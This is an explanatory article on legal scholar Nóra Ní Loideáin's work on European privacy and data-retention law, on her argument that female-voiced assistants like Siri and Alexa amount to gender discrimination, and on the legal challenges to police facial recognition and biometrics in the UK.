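# Nóra Ní Loideáin on AI, human rights law and gender bias

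## Who Nóra Ní Loideáin is and the law she works with

Nóra Ní Loideáin is a legal scholar of privacy, data protection and European human rights law. She directs the Information Law and Policy Centre at the University of London's Institute of Advanced Legal Studies, where she is also Reader in law, a rank equivalent to associate professor. Her name usually appears in her publications without accents, as Ni Loideain. Her early work was mostly about state surveillance of phone and internet records. Since about 2018 she has also written on AI, mainly on virtual personal assistants such as Siri and Alexa, and on police use of facial recognition and other biometrics (data about a person's body or behaviour). In this newer work she applies legal tests that she first worked with in surveillance law.

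### Career

Ní Loideáin studied arts and law at the National University of Ireland, Galway. Before becoming an academic, she worked as a clerk at the Irish Supreme Court and then advised on law and policy in the office of the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the Irish prosecution service. She then took a PhD in law at Cambridge. According to openDemocracy's author page *Nora Ni Loideain*, her PhD was on how the European right to private life influenced the Data Retention Directive, a 2006 EU law that made phone and internet companies store records of all their customers' communications.

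After a research post on technology and democracy at Cambridge, she became director of the Information Law and Policy Centre in May 2017. The centre had opened two years earlier to study how law restricts and enables the sharing of information. In 2024 she also became joint editor-in-chief of *International Data Privacy Law*, an Oxford University Press journal. The University of London's profile *Dr Nóra Ní Loideain* still lists her in both roles.

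Since 2019 she has advised the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, as a member of its Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group. The group announced her second three-year term in *Three existing BFEG committee members are reappointed* (2023). *Home Office ethics committee renamed to reflect broader focus* (2025) explains that the group became the Science and Technology Ethics Advisory Committee because its members were giving more and more advice on AI, machine learning and data ethics, though their formal remit stayed the same. She was reappointed in 2026. The committee gives independent advice but cannot decide policy. While serving on it, she co-wrote a 2024 report for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The report found the UK's legal framework for biometrics inadequate.

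### The Article 8 test

The law she uses most is Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), a treaty that binds 46 European states, including the UK. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints against those states. Article 8 gives everyone a right to respect for their private and family life, home and correspondence. But a public authority may interfere with this right if the interference is "in accordance with the law" and "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several listed aims, such as national security or the prevention of crime.

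Judges therefore ask in turn whether the state interfered with the right, whether the interference had a proper basis in law, whether it pursued one of the listed aims, and whether it was necessary, which includes being proportionate to that aim. Once a complainant has shown an interference, the state must succeed on all three remaining points.

Blanket retention of phone records shows how the test works. Under a retention law, phone companies must keep a record of who called whom, when, for how long and from where, but not what anyone said. They must do this for every customer, in case the police later want the records, which lawyers call metadata or communications data. The Strasbourg court ruled on a law of this kind in *Škoberne v. Slovenia* (2024). Milko Škoberne was a Slovenian judge convicted of taking bribes. During the investigation, a court had ordered phone companies to hand over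 nearly two years of call and location data. They could supply only fourteen months' worth, the period for which Slovenian law required them to store it, and the police used it to chart his contacts with two intermediaries.

Slovenia did not dispute that there had been an interference. The Strasbourg court has long held that storing data about someone's private life interferes with it, even if no one looks at the data, and that access by the authorities is a further interference. Governments used to argue that metadata was too minor to matter much. In *EU Law and Mass Internet Metadata Surveillance in the Post-Snowden Era* (2015), Ní Loideáin traces the court's rejection of that argument back to a British case of 1984, *Malone v. United Kingdom*. She shows why the argument fails with the example of Malte Spitz, a German Green politician who asked his phone company for everything it held on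 him and found that it had logged his location and phone use more than 35,000 times over six months.

Slovenia had a statute clear enough that anyone with a phone could know the company was keeping their records. But the Strasbourg court also requires "quality of law", which means that a surveillance statute must be accessible, foreseeable in its effects, and contain adequate safeguards against abuse. In surveillance cases the court examines those safeguards together with necessity, so a clear rule can still fail. Nobody disputed that the retention law served the legitimate aims of national security and fighting crime, and governments seldom lose on this point.

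Slovenia lost on the question of necessity. The judges accepted that phone records could be very useful to the police, though they noted that no empirical data had demonstrated this, but usefulness alone did not make storing them necessary. States have some latitude in choosing how to fight crime (the "margin of appreciation"), but they have less when the intrusion is more serious. This intrusion was serious because call and location records tied to a named person reveal friendships, movements and habits. The statute listed purposes ranging from criminal procedure to the economic interests of the state, but did not limit storage to what those purposes required. The fourteen-month limit was not enough to meet the necessity requirement.

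A Slovenian court had approved police access to the data on suspicion of a serious crime, and the national courts had thought that sufficient. The Strasbourg judges disagreed, because storage and access are separate interferences and each needs its own justification. Even a well-founded order for access could not make up for storage that was unlawful from the start. This part of the ruling matters well beyond phone records because it draws attention to the moment when the state, or a company acting for it, collects data on people whom nobody suspects of anything.

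The European Court of Human Rights rejected complaints in two cases where data retention was more limited. *Mass surveillance* (2025), by the court and the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights, summarises *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), in which companies had to store only basic details of people who bought prepaid SIM cards, such as name, address and date of birth. The court found no violation. In *Schuller v. Slovenia* (2025), a man convicted of attempted murder complained about a 2005 order for three months of call records for particular phone numbers. Slovenia had not yet passed its blanket retention law, and companies could keep such data only under specific conditions, for example for billing. The court rejected the complaint as manifestly ill-founded.

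### The 2025 book on data retention

Slovenia's retention rule came from the Data Retention Directive, which the EU passed quickly after the Madrid and London bombings of 2004 and 2005. The directive required every member state to have such a rule, with a storage period of between six months and two years. Ní Loideáin points out that the EU institutions offered no empirical evidence for storing data that long, and that the European Commission had favoured a maximum of one year in its own impact assessment. Constitutional courts in several countries, including Germany and Romania, struck down the national versions.

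In April 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which sits in Luxembourg and interprets EU law, annulled the directive itself in *Digital Rights Ireland*. It objected that the directive covered practically everyone in Europe without requiring any link to serious crime, that it let national authorities reach the data without prior review by a court or other independent body, and that it set a minimum storage period regardless of how useful the data were. Ní Loideáin welcomed the judgment and described it as the first time the CJEU had struck down an entire EU law for breaching the EU's charter of rights.

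Her book *EU Data Privacy Law and Serious Crime* (2025) returns to the subject of her PhD. It examines Article 8 ECHR in the case law of both European courts, the drafting and review of the directive, and national court rulings. It ends with a later EU law on airline passengers' booking data. She identifies three developments that threaten the right to private life in Europe: the two courts' standards converge on some points and diverge on others, relations between the CJEU and national courts are strained, and the CJEU has taken the lead among EU institutions in making data retention policy.

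The CJEU and the Strasbourg court now largely agree about blanket retention for fighting ordinary crime, and the Strasbourg court relied on *Digital Rights Ireland* when it decided *Škoberne*. They have differed more on intelligence work. In 2020 the CJEU held that Britain could not make companies pass all users' traffic and location data to its security agencies in bulk. A year later, in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom*, the Strasbourg court accepted bulk interception in principle but faulted the British system for lacking safeguards such as independent authorisation. The programmes were not identical, but a government could fairly conclude from the two judgments that the CJEU wanted bulk surveillance stopped, while the Strasbourg court would allow it with better supervision.

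National courts kept referring the same question to the CJEU. In 2022 alone, the CJEU repeated its objection to general retention in cases from Ireland, Germany, France and Bulgaria. It also told national judges that they could not postpone the effect of a finding that their country's retention law was invalid. Nearly twelve years after the CJEU struck down the directive, the Czech Republic still required everyone's connection and location data to be stored for six months. Its Supreme Court found this rule contrary to EU law in January 2026, as heise online reported in *Czech Republic*.

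The leading role of the CJEU is the most surprising item on her list, because she had warmly welcomed its 2014 judgment. But she had already called one part of that judgment a policy recommendation. The court had objected that the directive did not keep the data inside the EU, a point neither national court in the case had raised. Later, with no new directive in place, the CJEU set rules that one would expect to find in legislation. States may order general retention only for a limited time and when they face a serious and genuine threat to national security. For serious crime, they may order retention targeted at particular groups or places. They may also require companies to store everyone's internet addresses for a limited period, and all users' basic identity details with no fixed limit.

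A court that makes policy in this way can also relax it case by case, without a parliamentary vote. Critics think this has begun. *Of Minor Benefits and Major Costs* (2024), published on Verfassungsblog, argued that a later ruling, *La Quadrature du Net II*, tilted the balance towards retention. The EU's legislative institutions may now take the subject back. The Commission had planned to propose new retention rules by mid-2026, but in July it was still assessing the responses to its consultation, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026).

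### Data protection, discrimination and impact assessments

In 2014 the CJEU applied the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has been in force since 2009. Article 7 of the Charter, on private and family life, is the counterpart to Article 8 ECHR. Article 8 of the Charter covers the protection of personal data, a separate right that has no article of its own in the Convention. Under Article 8 of the Charter, organisations must process personal data fairly, for specified purposes, and with the person's consent or on some other basis laid down by law. People have the right to see the data held about them and have errors corrected, and an independent authority must supervise compliance.

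The two rights overlap but differ. Under Article 8 ECHR, a complainant has to show that something affected their private life, and can only complain against a state. Data protection applies whenever an organisation handles information about an identifiable person, however mundane the information. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that sets out the detailed duties, also binds private companies directly, which makes data protection the more obvious right to use against a firm such as Apple or Amazon. But the Charter is narrower than the Convention in that it binds member states only when they are implementing EU law. It ceased to be part of UK law after Brexit, while the Convention still binds the UK, so a challenge to a British police force starts from Article 8 ECHR.

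Article 21 of the Charter prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, race, disability and age. Under European equality law, direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as when a police force refuses to hire women. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule or practice looks neutral but puts one group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. For example, requiring every police recruit to be at least 1.70 metres tall excludes far more women than men. Whether or not it meant to exclude women, the force must show that the height rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it, which is much like the last stage of the Article 8 ECHR test.

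That last feature makes indirect discrimination the more useful idea for AI, where openly discriminatory instructions are rare and the people at a disadvantage may not know that a system has sorted them. In 2015, before she wrote about AI itself, Ní Loideáin warned that profiles built from people's internet use could shut some groups out of jobs or services, and that people who do not know they have been excluded are unlikely to organise and bring a claim.

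Under Article 35 of the GDPR, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before processing personal data in a way likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The assessment must describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to the people concerned and set out measures to reduce them. The organisation does this itself, and consults the regulator if a high risk would remain. Article 35 refers to rights and freedoms in general, so it covers discrimination as well as loss of privacy. Ní Loideáin and Rachel Adams relied on that breadth when they proposed the DPIA as one remedy for the female design of voice assistants.

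## Siri, Alexa and Cortana: are female voice assistants discriminatory?

Between 2018 and 2021 Ní Loideáin wrote several papers on virtual personal assistants with Rachel Adams, who began the work as an early-career researcher at the Information Law and Policy Centre. They argue that Apple, Amazon and Microsoft gave their assistants the character of an obliging woman, that using one every day strengthens the idea that women are there to serve, and that this amounts to indirect discrimination. They then consider whether data protection impact assessments (DPIAs), American consumer law or the UN Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination Against Women (CEDAW) could be used to make the companies change the design.

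### Names, voices and scripts

Ní Loideáin and Adams set out their evidence in a 2018 article on Siri, Alexa and Microsoft's Cortana. All three had a female voice, which they say behavioural economists consider less threatening. Siri is a Nordic name meaning a beautiful woman who leads you to victory, and Alexa comes from Greek words for a defender of men. Microsoft took Cortana from the *Halo* video games, where she is an aide with a transparent, unclothed body. When a user said "You're a bitch", Siri's scripted reply was "I'd blush if I could" and Alexa's was "Well thanks for the feedback".

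The etymologies are the weakest part of this evidence, since a user who does not know them can hardly absorb a stereotype from them. The designers said they picked the names because their clear sounds are easy for speech software to recognise. Amazon traces Alexa to the ancient library of Alexandria, but it is still a common name for women.

Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2021), in *Alexa, Google, Siri*, studied how users saw the assistants by collecting 39,123 customer reviews and forum posts and counting the pronouns used for each one. For Alexa, between 70 and 77 per cent of the pronouns were "she" or "her", depending on the website. For Siri the figure was 81 per cent, even though Siri also had male voices. Google Assistant had a female default voice but no woman's name, and its figure was 37 per cent in app reviews and 11 per cent on Reddit, where most people wrote "it". The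 products differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that the name matters a good deal, and a company that wants a clear-sounding name does not have to choose a woman's.

The wording of the replies seems to have mattered less by then. The same researchers asked each assistant 100 everyday questions and measured how similar the vocabulary of its answers was to lists of female and male words. All three assistants' answers were slightly closer to the female list, but the similarity scores were about 0.15 for both lists and differed by less than 0.01. A test like this would miss a reply such as "I'd blush if I could", which is demeaning because of the insult it answers.

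*Artificial intelligence has a gender bias problem* (Adams, 2019) gives a clearer example of gendered scripting. Samsung's assistant Bixby had a female and a male voice, and each gave a different scripted reply when a user said "Let's talk dirty". Both voices belonged to the same product, so the difference presumably came from what Samsung's writers thought suitable for a woman and for a man.

Companies also say that customers prefer female voices. Gendered Innovations, a Stanford University project on sex and gender in research, reports that they rely on this preference most for software meant to help users. *Inclusive Conversational AI*, an article from the British technology trade association techUK, notes that the preference may itself reflect bias. The preference is also uncertain. Abercrombie and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which most participants said they preferred a robotic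 or gender-neutral voice to a recognisably male or female one. European judges have also been wary of accepting customers' wishes as an excuse for discrimination. In *Bougnaoui* (2017), the CJEU held that an employer could not rely on a customer's objection to dealing with a woman in a headscarf.

### Does obedience do harm?

Ní Loideáin and Adams object to giving a female name, voice and manner to an assistant that constantly obeys and has no right to refuse, because this presents women as assistants and men as the people they assist. Obedience alone is not sexist, since a satnav also obeys.

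In *Female Servitude by Default and Social Harm*, Ní Loideáin and Adams (2019) use legal theory to explain how female voice assistants do harm. They draw on Mireille Hildebrandt's argument that technologies reproduce our prejudices in new ways that affect us in turn, and quote the American legal scholar Julie Cohen, who describes such technologies as "continually, imminently mediating and pre-empting our beliefs and choices". On this view, someone who gives orders to Alexa all day comes to expect the same compliance from women. The effect could spread to others in the room who hear the exchange, and eventually to society at large.

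The evidence for this causal claim is thin. In *Most AI assistants are feminine and it's fuelling dangerous stereotypes and abuse* (2026), Ramona Vijeyarasa, a law professor at the University of Technology Sydney, collects the figures that campaigners tend to use. She cites a 2025 study in which up to half of exchanges between people and machines were verbally abusive, and a 2020 study that put the figure between 10 and 44 per cent. The Brazilian bank Bradesco counted 95,000 sexually harassing messages to its female chatbot in one year.

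Her most useful example is a 2023 experiment that compared agents of different genders. Sex was the focus of 18 per cent of users' interactions with a female agent, 10 per cent with a male one and 2 per cent with a robot that had no gender. So people treated the female agent worse, but the male agent's share was still five times the robot's, which suggests that replacing female voices with male ones would solve only part of the problem.

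These figures describe how people treat machines, and none of them shows that someone who insults Alexa then treats women worse. Vijeyarasa herself presents this spillover as a risk. A direct test would randomly assign people a female, male or genderless assistant, let them use it for some months, and then compare how they treated women. Madeleine Steeds, a researcher at University College Dublin, has worked on a related question, whether using an assistant affects people's gender stereotypes, according to ADAPT Centre's *The Human-Computer Interaction@UCD Seminar*. Even a small effect could matter, because the world had more than 8 billion voice assistants by 2024.

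### Is it indirect discrimination?

Ní Loideáin and Adams argue that female voice assistants are discriminatory and that their design falls under Article 21 of the EU Charter. This stretches the usual idea of discrimination. A police force with a height rule rejects particular applicants, whereas women can buy Alexa on the same terms as men. On their account, women are disadvantaged later, through other people whose views the assistant has shaped. The lack of evidence for this effect is therefore a legal problem as well as a scientific one, because a court would want to know what disadvantage women faced.

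They also write that the choice of a female voice is "far from a neutral practice", although indirect discrimination concerns practices that look neutral. One could reply that the practice looks neutral because every customer gets the same voice. Still, this mismatch suggests that their real complaint is about stereotyping, which equality law deals with poorly. The EU's 2004 directive on sex discrimination in goods and services covers access and supply but expressly excludes the content of media and advertising. In *Legal Experts' Opinion on Draft GR 41 on Gender Stereotyping* (May 2026), a group of scholars and campaigners told the UN committee monitoring CEDAW that stereotyping is outside existing anti-discrimination legislation.

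### CEDAW and the UN Guiding Principles

CEDAW is a better fit because it explicitly addresses stereotypes. Article 5(a) requires states to work to eliminate prejudices and practices based on "stereotyped roles for men and women", and Article 2 requires them to act against discrimination by private enterprises. Adams and Ní Loideáin apply these duties to Siri and Alexa in *Addressing indirect discrimination and gender stereotypes in AI virtual personal assistants* (2019).

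A government, rather than Apple or Amazon, would first have to pass or enforce a law against the discriminatory design and give women a way to complain. The CEDAW Committee could press the government to do so, but it has no power over companies. *CEDAW at 45* (Ortego, 2026) counts 189 states that have joined the convention. The United States, where Apple, Amazon and Microsoft are based, signed it in 1980 but has never ratified it.

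Adams and Ní Loideáin consider the companies' own responsibilities under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, a business should find out how its products affect human rights, prevent or reduce harm, and help remedy any it has caused. Amazon, for instance, would examine Alexa's default voice and replies as it might examine working conditions at a supplier. But the principles are not binding, and Adams and Ní Loideáin acknowledge that states have had limited success in making multinational companies comply with human rights standards.

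The committee has since moved towards their position. In October 2026 it adopted General Recommendation No. 41, on gender stereotypes, which Ortego describes as strengthening the idea that states must transform society as well as their laws. In the March draft, *CEDAW General Recommendation No. 41 on Dismantling Gender Stereotypes* (2026), the committee took the view that every gender stereotype, including those people see as positive, contributes to discrimination and therefore violates women's rights. A cheerful, helpful female assistant looks like one of these positive stereotypes. In the draft, the committee also named speech and audio AI as a field where stereotypes are common, and called on states to regulate companies and require the prevention and redress of stereotypes in AI.

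On that reading, nobody would have to prove that Alexa changes how men behave, because the stereotype would be enough. This is the most favourable development for the argument since 2019. But a general recommendation is the committee's interpretation of the treaty and does not bind states as the treaty does, so a woman who objected to Siri would still need to rely on a national law.

### A DPIA that covers stereotypes

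A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) would put the duty directly on the companies. In *Alexa to Siri and the GDPR* (2020), Ní Loideáin and Adams propose assessments that go beyond privacy and make companies consider the social impact of their products. Before launching an assistant, Apple would have to consider whether the assistant's name, voice and replies could reinforce discrimination, and record how it planned to reduce the risk, for example by offering several voices with no default. The data protection authorities, chiefly Ireland's for Apple and Microsoft and Luxembourg's for Amazon, could ask to see the assessment and fine a company that failed to carry out a required one. They would not need to prove actual harm, because the duty begins when a high risk is likely.

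However, the GDPR governs only the processing of personal data, and a design team doesn't process anyone's data when it chooses a voice. An assistant does process personal data when it records and interprets a request, but it would process the same data with a male voice. *A full house* (2021), an analysis of how the GDPR applies to voice assistants, concentrates on consent, privacy by design and profiling, all of which concern what companies do with users' information.

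The wording of Article 35 gives Ní Loideáin and Adams a possible answer. Companies must consider the context of the processing as well as its nature, scope and purposes, and a servile female character is arguably part of the context in which people hand over their data. The duty also arises from risks to "natural persons", which would include women who have never used Alexa. But the article later requires the assessment to address risks to "data subjects", the people whose data the company handles. A regulator could reasonably decide that a default voice falls outside the article.

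The authors themselves doubted that a DPIA would be enough, and wanted it to be only one part of a wider policy. Past efforts against sex discrimination, they write, show that equality requires specific policies against the structural causes of discrimination, and this aim could get lost among the many interests that data protection covers. Calvi (2024), in *Data Protection Impact Assessment under the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, asks whether a DPIA can correct the imbalance of power between those who control information and the marginalised people it is about. She notes that scholars and regulators think it promising, but only a feminist critique could show whether their optimism is justified. Another, practical weakness is that companies do not have to publish their assessments, so women's groups may never learn whether anyone considered the assistant's female voice.

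Data protection law applies much more readily to Nadia, a virtual assistant developed for Australia's National Disability Insurance Agency. Ní Loideáin, Adams and Damian Clifford examined it in *Gender as Emotive AI and the Case of 'Nadia'* (2021). Nadia was female too, but it also used machine learning to monitor sensitive health and biometric data, and AI designed to induce emotion. Its intended users were disabled people, who are already at greater risk of human rights violations. The three authors assess it against EU law and the ECHR, neither of which binds Australia, and discuss what rules could have protected users.

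Nadia's monitoring of people's health and emotions is plainly data processing, so there is no need to argue that choosing a voice is too. The operator was a public body, the kind of organisation that Article 8 ECHR restrains in Europe. The female design may also affect privacy, because if a warm female manner leads people to disclose more, it is part of how the agency would have collected their data.

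### The Federal Trade Commission

Because all three companies are American, Ní Loideáin and Adams also consider the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, in their 2019 paper. The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" commercial practices, and they consider whether gendering assistants could count as unfair. The agency would have to investigate Apple, Amazon or Microsoft and either bring a case or reach a settlement. Ní Loideáin and Adams also ask whether its data protection work could include impact assessments that go beyond privacy. The FTC could impose these through a settlement, since its orders often require a company to submit to outside assessments for twenty years.

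Of the laws that Ní Loideáin and Adams consider, the FTC Act's ban on unfair practices looks the least likely to work. A practice is unfair under the Act only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The harm that Ní Loideáin and Adams describe falls on women in general, most of whom are not complaining as customers. A customer who dislikes a female voice can now often choose another, and the companies would cite customer preference as a benefit. The FTC also said in its 1980 policy statement on unfairness that emotional and other subjective harm is not ordinarily enough to make a practice unfair.

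### What has changed since 2018

The companies have dropped some of the replies that Ní Loideáin and Adams criticised. The table compares their 2018 examples with answers that Abercrombie and colleagues obtained in April 2021 and with later answers from Gendered Innovations.

| Assistant | Reply to "You're a bitch", 2018 | Later reply | Reply about its gender, 2018 | Reply about its gender, 2021 |
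|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | "I'd blush if I could" | "I don't know how to respond to that" | "I exist beyond your human concept of gender" | "I am gender-less, like cacti and certain species of fish" |
| Alexa | "Well thanks for the feedback" | "I'm not sure what outcome you expect" | "I'm female in nature" | "As an AI, I don't have a gender" |
| Cortana | "Well, that's not going to get us anywhere" | Microsoft discontinued Cortana | "I'm female. But I'm not a woman" | – |

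The assistants no longer give flirtatious replies, but Gendered Innovations points out that they still deflect insults without objecting. Apple made a larger change in March 2021, when it announced that users would pick Siri's voice during setup. Siri had previously defaulted to a female voice in 17 of its 21 languages, including American English. Amazon added a male-sounding voice to Alexa later that year. A voice designed to sound genderless, such as the Danish project Q, may achieve less than intended, because people tend to hear ambiguous voices as male or female anyway.

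These changes are hard to attribute to the legal argument. Gendered Innovations credits public scrutiny for the new replies, and Apple's decision followed a recommendation in a 2019 UNESCO report. The project does treat the work of Ní Loideáin and Adams as an innovation, because they showed that existing laws might apply to a problem that others had treated as one of ethics or design. It also states their conclusion more firmly than they sometimes did. According to the project, the assistants discriminate in ways that are illegal under international law, but in 2020 Ní Loideáin and Adams wrote only that the gendering "may pose a societal harm".

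The EU's AI Act does not settle the question. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses, such as recruitment and policing, and Vijeyarasa expects most assistants to fall outside that category. She also thinks gender stereotyping falls far short of the practices the act bans, although an assistant that distorted someone's behaviour and promoted dangerous conduct could be illegal. The main duty for an ordinary assistant is to make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine. A system like Nadia would face stricter rules, because the act either bans emotion recognition or classes it as high-risk.

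Vijeyarasa wants legislators to treat gendered harm as high-risk, require companies to assess it, and penalise those that fail to reduce it. This resembles what Ní Loideáin and Adams wanted from the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), but it would not depend on whether a voice counts as data processing. Canada already requires gender-based impact assessments for government systems, though not for private companies.

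## Police facial recognition and the case for new biometrics law

Ní Loideáin's work on police facial recognition addresses a more traditional human rights problem than her work on voice assistants, because a public authority collects the data. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. No Act of Parliament specifically governs it. Ní Loideáin argues that one should, and her main example is the case of Edward Bridges, the first in the world about whether the police could lawfully use the technology.

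### Bridges v South Wales Police

South Wales Police began testing live facial recognition in 2017. Its system, AFR Locate, took the feed from CCTV cameras, measured each face it detected and compared the measurements with those of custody photographs on a watchlist. If two faces were similar enough to pass the force's threshold, the system alerted an officer, who compared the images and decided whether to approach the person. The system deleted everyone else's data almost immediately. The force may have scanned around 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018, nearly all of them belonging to people it did not suspect of anything.

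Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, said the system had captured him in a busy shopping area in December 2017 and at a protest in March 2018. Supported by the campaign group Liberty, he argued that the police had no legal power to use the system, or that any rules they had were too loose. He wanted the law to say where the police could deploy the cameras, whom they could put on a watchlist, where the photographs could come from and how long they could keep the data. Legislation already set such limits for fingerprints and DNA.

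The High Court rejected his claim in 2019. Nobody disputed that scanning his face interfered with his private life, but the judges found the common law powers of the police "amply sufficient" to justify it. These powers come from court decisions rather than statute, and let the police gather information provided they do not use intrusive methods such as entering someone's home. The judges thought facial recognition no more intrusive than ordinary CCTV. They also held that existing legislation, codes of practice and the force's own policies made its use foreseeable enough. The force's data protection paperwork "just about passed muster", according to *Key points from the Bridges facial recognition appeal* on the barristers' blog Panopticon.

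The Court of Appeal reversed the lower court's decision in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Bridges won on three of his five grounds. Deka Chambers called this a narrow victory in *Judgment in Bridges* (2020).

On his first successful ground, the judges found that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The national code on surveillance cameras did not specify what a force's policy should contain on either point. The force's own documents allowed it to include people about whom it wanted intelligence, which could mean almost anyone, and did not limit the locations. The scheme was therefore not "in accordance with the law" and breached Article 8 ECHR.

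The second concerned the DPIA. The force had written one on the assumption that its scheme complied with Article 8. Since the scheme did not, the court held that the force had failed to properly assess the risks to people's rights or plan for them. This gives some support to the hopes that Ní Loideáin and Adams placed in the DPIA, because the judges were willing to examine what the assessment contained as well as whether it existed, although they did so only after Bridges had sued.

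Bridges also won on the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. South Wales Police had never tried to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data, for commercial reasons. The court had no clear evidence that the software was biased, but the force had a duty to investigate and could not leave this to its supplier. Having an officer check each alert did not satisfy that duty.

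Bridges lost on proportionality, and on a technical point about the force's data protection policy. The judges thought the effect on him was negligible and the potential benefit to the public great. The cameras had also scanned many thousands of other people, but in the judges' view a negligible effect on each person did not become serious when added up. This is hard to reconcile with *Škoberne*, in which the Strasbourg court later objected to blanket storage. The best argument for treating the cases differently is that AFR Locate deleted most faces within moments.

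### Ní Loideáin's reading of the case

Ní Loideáin discusses the case in *Lawfulness and Police Use of Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom* (2024), a chapter that deals only with the legality part of the Article 8 test. She considers the Court of Appeal's judgment an important precedent, but thinks it made limited use of the Strasbourg court's standards. For secret surveillance, that court had developed six minimum safeguards. The law should specify:

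- the offences for which the police may use the measure
- the categories of people it may affect
- how long it may last
- how the police examine, use and store the data
- what precautions apply when they share it
- when they must erase it

The Court of Appeal found fault only with the "who" and "where" rules, and the High Court had not discussed any of the six safeguards.

She attributes this partly to the Strasbourg court, which she thinks has become less demanding in two ways. It now requires fewer safeguards for measures it considers less intrusive. It also often examines legality and necessity together, so it may never say whether the law itself was good enough. She calls this an "à la carte" approach.

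Her main example is *Catt v. United Kingdom* (2019). The police had kept more than sixty records of John Catt's attendance at protests on an "extremism" database, although he was never charged with violence. The Strasbourg court noted "significant ambiguity" in the criteria for collecting the data, but decided that it did not need to rule on legality and found for Catt because the retention was disproportionate. This left open whether the UK's common law powers were an adequate legal basis for such a database. The High Court relied on the same broad powers in *Bridges*.

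One objection, made by the High Court, is that the six safeguards were a response to secret surveillance, whereas the police use live facial recognition openly. Ní Loideáin replies that the Strasbourg court has also demanded strict safeguards for biometric data, especially when a machine processes it. Openness helps less than it seems to, because someone who sees a police camera van still cannot tell who is on the watchlist or how readily the system will produce a match.

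The Strasbourg court first ruled on facial recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia* in July 2023, a case she does not cover. Moscow police had used the technology to identify a peaceful protester from online pictures, and apparently to find him in the metro. The court called for detailed rules and strong safeguards, and strongly doubted the quality of the Russian law. But it decided the case on necessity, much as it had in *Catt*.

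Ní Loideáin also questions the courts' assumption that live facial recognition is more invasive than searching stored images. With stored footage, the police could trace someone's movements and attendance at protests over months or years. She sees no reason to treat this as less intrusive than identifying the person once in the street.

*Bridges* did not lead to tight national rules. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards in England and Wales, issued non-binding guidance broad enough to let forces put possible victims on watchlists. South Wales Police's later data protection impact assessment allowed for witnesses too. The College recommended that forces also get expert legal advice.

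Ní Loideáin's most specific proposal is for legislation that makes police forces publish their match threshold and explain any departure from the manufacturer's default. A lower threshold catches more wanted people but also produces more false matches. Tests of the software used by South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) showed that at lower settings these errors fell disproportionately on Black people. The requirements would take little effort to meet, and they would let outsiders check a decision that affects both accuracy and discrimination.

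She also describes a change in the British debate, where the earlier approach was to combine existing law with new ethical standards for AI. After *Bridges*, calls for legislation grew, including two in 2022 from a House of Lords committee and an independent legal review for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and AI. The institute argued in *Countermeasures* (2022) that even accurate systems could do harm if the police used them to watch marginalised communities too closely.

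Ní Loideáin has given evidence to Parliament on Article 8 and digital technology, and she thinks Parliament should settle this question. She argues that courts act only when someone sues, consider only the issues in that case, and do not make rules systematically or from a broad base of evidence. But legislation would not guarantee compliance with Article 8, as *Škoberne v Slovenia* showed.

### The 2024 CETaS study

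*Bridges* was about identifying people. In March 2024, Stockwell, Hughes, Carolyn Ashurst and Ní Loideáin looked at a wider range of systems in a study for CETaS, *The Future of Biometric Technology for Policing and Law Enforcement*. They interviewed 35 experts, held a workshop with police, government and regulators, and surveyed a nationally representative sample of 662 people. The findings and recommendations below are those of all four authors.

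Their main criticism is that UK law does not adequately distinguish between proven and unproven systems. They count fingerprints, DNA and facial matching as proven. They say inferential biometrics, which use bodily data to guess someone's emotion, honesty or behaviour, often lack a sound scientific basis, and they have similar doubts about systems that sort people into categories such as age groups. They expect both kinds to spread over the next five to ten years.

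The legal definition of biometric data makes the problem worse, because it covers only data that can identify a particular person. A camera that guessed whether a passer-by was angry, without identifying them, might escape the stricter rules that apply to facial recognition, even though there is much less reason to trust its results. The four authors therefore want a new legal category of "biometrics-based data" that includes inference and classification.

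Their division is a little too simple. They group age estimation with emotion recognition, but a tester can check an estimated age against a birth certificate, and no comparable record exists of what someone felt. Facial matching can also work well in a passport office and worse in a crowd at dusk. A law would have to require that each system be assessed in the setting where the police plan to use it, and the authors' recommendations do focus on specific uses.

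The survey suggests that the public makes a similar distinction. Sixty per cent of respondents were comfortable with the police using identification systems, such as facial recognition to find suspects in crowds, but only 29 per cent were comfortable with inferential ones such as polygraphs. That gap is far larger than the sampling error, about four percentage points for a survey of this size. Fifty-three per cent expected the benefits of biometrics to outweigh the concerns, and 24 per cent expected the reverse.

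More respondents were willing to trust the police with these systems (79 per cent) than employers (42 per cent) or retailers (38 per cent), and 57 per cent were uncomfortable with the police and private companies sharing biometric data. For most uses, respondents preferred regulation to a ban, though 63 per cent wanted to ban novel biometric systems that assess people in job interviews. These answers give the police a reasonable case for using facial recognition, but not for using every system marketed as biometric.

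The authors recommend that an independent body, such as the National Physical Laboratory, test systems before deployment against minimum standards for error rates and fairness between groups. If the laboratory could not establish that a disputed system worked, the police would not be allowed to use it. The authors also call for a public register of the systems that police forces buy and use, professional guidance on searching stored images, and a code of practice on the equality duty. They say trials should use volunteers or synthetic data before they involve the public.

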